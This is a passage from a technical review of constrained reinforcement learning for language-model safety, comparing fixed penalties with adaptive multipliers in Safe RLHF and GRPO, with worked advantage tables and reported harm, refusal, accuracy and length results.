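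The fixed penalty produced a higher share of safe answers than the multiplier with both cost models, by 6 and 18 percentage points. The larger gap may partly reflect the multiplier's settings. CS-RLHF's costs lie between 0 and 1, so the excess over the limit is always small. With Safe RLHF's published step size of 0.04, an excess of 0.3 would raise a multiplier of 1 by only about 1.2% per update. The test prompts also came from the dataset that the researchers built to train and test their own cost model.

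People also compared the full methods on 1,172 prompts. CS-RLHF beat Safe RLHF 602 to 503 on helpfulness and 677 to 455 on harmlessness. It beat SACPO 695 to 461 on helpfulness but only 554 to 509 on harmlessness. These comparisons change both the cost model and the penalty, so they are weaker evidence about the penalty's effect than the combined experiment.

### How GRPO changes the price of cost

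Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) standardizes scores within each group of answers to the same prompt. As the previous section showed, standardizing after combining reward and cost can cancel the multiplier. Standardizing them separately avoids this but changes how heavily cost is weighted against reward.

Suppose two answers in a group of four are risky, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and two are cautious, with a reward and cost of 0. The risky answers are better when the multiplier ν is below 2. The table gives the risky answers' advantage under three rules.

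| ν | Combined, not divided | Combined, then standardized | Standardized, then combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2.1 | −0.05 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Combining before standardizing keeps the turning point at 2, but the update is equally strong on either side of it. Standardizing first lets the update change gradually but moves the turning point to 1. In the original units, standardizing first multiplies the penalty weight by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The ratio here is 1/0.5 = 2, so ν = 1.5 acts like a weight of 3.

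The ratio also varies from prompt to prompt. If the risky answers had a reward of 10 for the same cost, the true turning point would be 10, but after separate standardization it would still be 1. An adaptive multiplier can correct the average penalty per unit of cost but cannot restore the differences between prompts. The policy may then meet the limit while giving up reward on prompts where a small increase in cost would bring a large benefit. A fixed penalty factor does not correct even the average. Dividing rewards and costs by their standard deviations over the whole batch would at least give every prompt in the batch the same penalty per unit of cost.

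Girgis and colleagues show that combining the components before standardizing is equivalent to standardizing them separately and then multiplying each weight by the ratio of its component's standard deviation to that of the combined signal. As with length limits, even a tiny multiplier has its full effect in a group where all the rewards are equal. This may explain their results in a small grid world, where the agent had to reach a goal while keeping two kinds of violation below 1%. Combining first drove both violation rates almost to zero early in training, although the multipliers were small. With separate standardization, the rates rose towards their limits and training was more stable across five seeds.

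The other repair is to skip the division by the standard deviation. Çağatan and colleagues did this in their alignment experiments, subtracting the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. Han tested advantages without this division on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads images and text, using 1,037 adversarial prompts. With corrected scores, the harm rate was 6.1%, compared with 13.1% without a limit. Separate standardization lowered it further, to 4.8%, but the undivided version moved less than half as far from the reference model in KL divergence.

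The harm rate also fell as Han tightened the limit, with limits of 20%, 10% and 5% giving harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. But a limit on the average does not protect against every kind of prompt. On an unseen benchmark that hides harmful intent in optimized images, the model trained with a 10% limit still gave harmful answers 12.8% of the time, compared with 28.9% for ordinary GRPO.

### Multipliers against fixed weights in GRPO

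Some GRPO methods give each objective a fixed weight instead of a multiplier. *GDPO* (2026) standardizes each reward separately because adding them first loses information. For example, if one of two answers satisfies no objectives, adding the rewards first gives advantages of 1 and −1 whether the other answer satisfies one objective or two. With separate standardization, the advantages are 2 and −2 if the other answer satisfies two.

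Girgis and colleagues compared GDPO with their own method on school mathematics problems, using the same Qwen2.5 models. Both methods favoured short answers, but only theirs used multipliers to keep accuracy up. The table shows the share of correct answers and their average length in tokens.

| Model size | GDPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% / 297 | 71.2% / 293 |
| 3 billion | 77.0% / 330 | 80.2% / 350 |
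| 7 billion | 76.8% / 127 | 88.7% / 257 |

With the largest model, GDPO halved answer length but lost 12 percentage points of accuracy. The multiplier protected accuracy when brevity was easier to improve.

On their driving benchmark, the starting model scored 0.651 on real scenes. Separate standardization with equal fixed weights lowered the score to 0.490. With 80% of the weight on staying in the drivable area, the starting model's main weakness, the score was 0.623. The version with multipliers reached 0.774. The researchers tried only these two sets of weights, so a better set may exist, but finding it would take the kind of search that a multiplier is meant to avoid.

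Han also compared a fixed penalty weight of 2 on harm with an adaptive multiplier, running each once. The harm rate was 9.7% with the fixed weight and 7.1% with the multiplier, which ended near 2.1. Both models refused 4% of harmless requests. The score correction may account for part of the difference in harm rate.

These results don't contradict Pandit and colleagues' experiment, because they concern fixed weights that apply even below the limit, not a hinge.

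Other researchers have started to use constrained GRPO as a baseline. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that make clinical decisions, with separate constraints on safety and diagnostic costs.

### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer has the same score. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) found that half of its groups of eight answers were entirely unsafe and so had zero advantages. A multiplier cannot help in such a group because multiplying a zero advantage leaves it at zero. When all the advantages are zero, the paper's method adds safe reference answers for the model to learn from.

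Han avoided such groups by choosing prompts on which the starting model gave both harmful and harmless answers. Of 598 candidates, 130 met this condition, and he trained on 120 of them. This makes training more efficient but leaves out the prompts on which all four sampled answers were harmful.

Using RePO's rectified cost in GRPO would also give borderline answers, where the cost model is least reliable, as much influence as clearly dangerous ones. If three answers have a rectified cost of 0 and the fourth has a cost of 0.01, standardization penalizes the fourth as strongly as if its cost were 10.

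### Switching between accuracy and length

*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies CRPO's own rule, which makes one choice for the whole policy, to shorten a language model's reasoning while limiting the loss of accuracy. At each step, the current model and a fixed reference model answer the same batch of problems. If the current model's accuracy is below the reference's by more than a permitted loss plus the switching tolerance η, the update raises accuracy. Otherwise, it shortens the reasoning. A second stage improves the reasoning while keeping it short.

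This rule needs no multiplier, and it needs no cost model because the problems have known answers. But it requires running the reference model on every batch, and small batches make the choice unreliable. Suppose the current and reference models each solve 80% of problems, a batch has 64 problems, and the accuracy threshold is 2 percentage points below the reference model's accuracy on the batch. If their errors were independent, the current model would fall below the threshold about 39% of the time despite being just as accurate. The true rate should be lower because both models answer the same problems, so their errors partly coincide.
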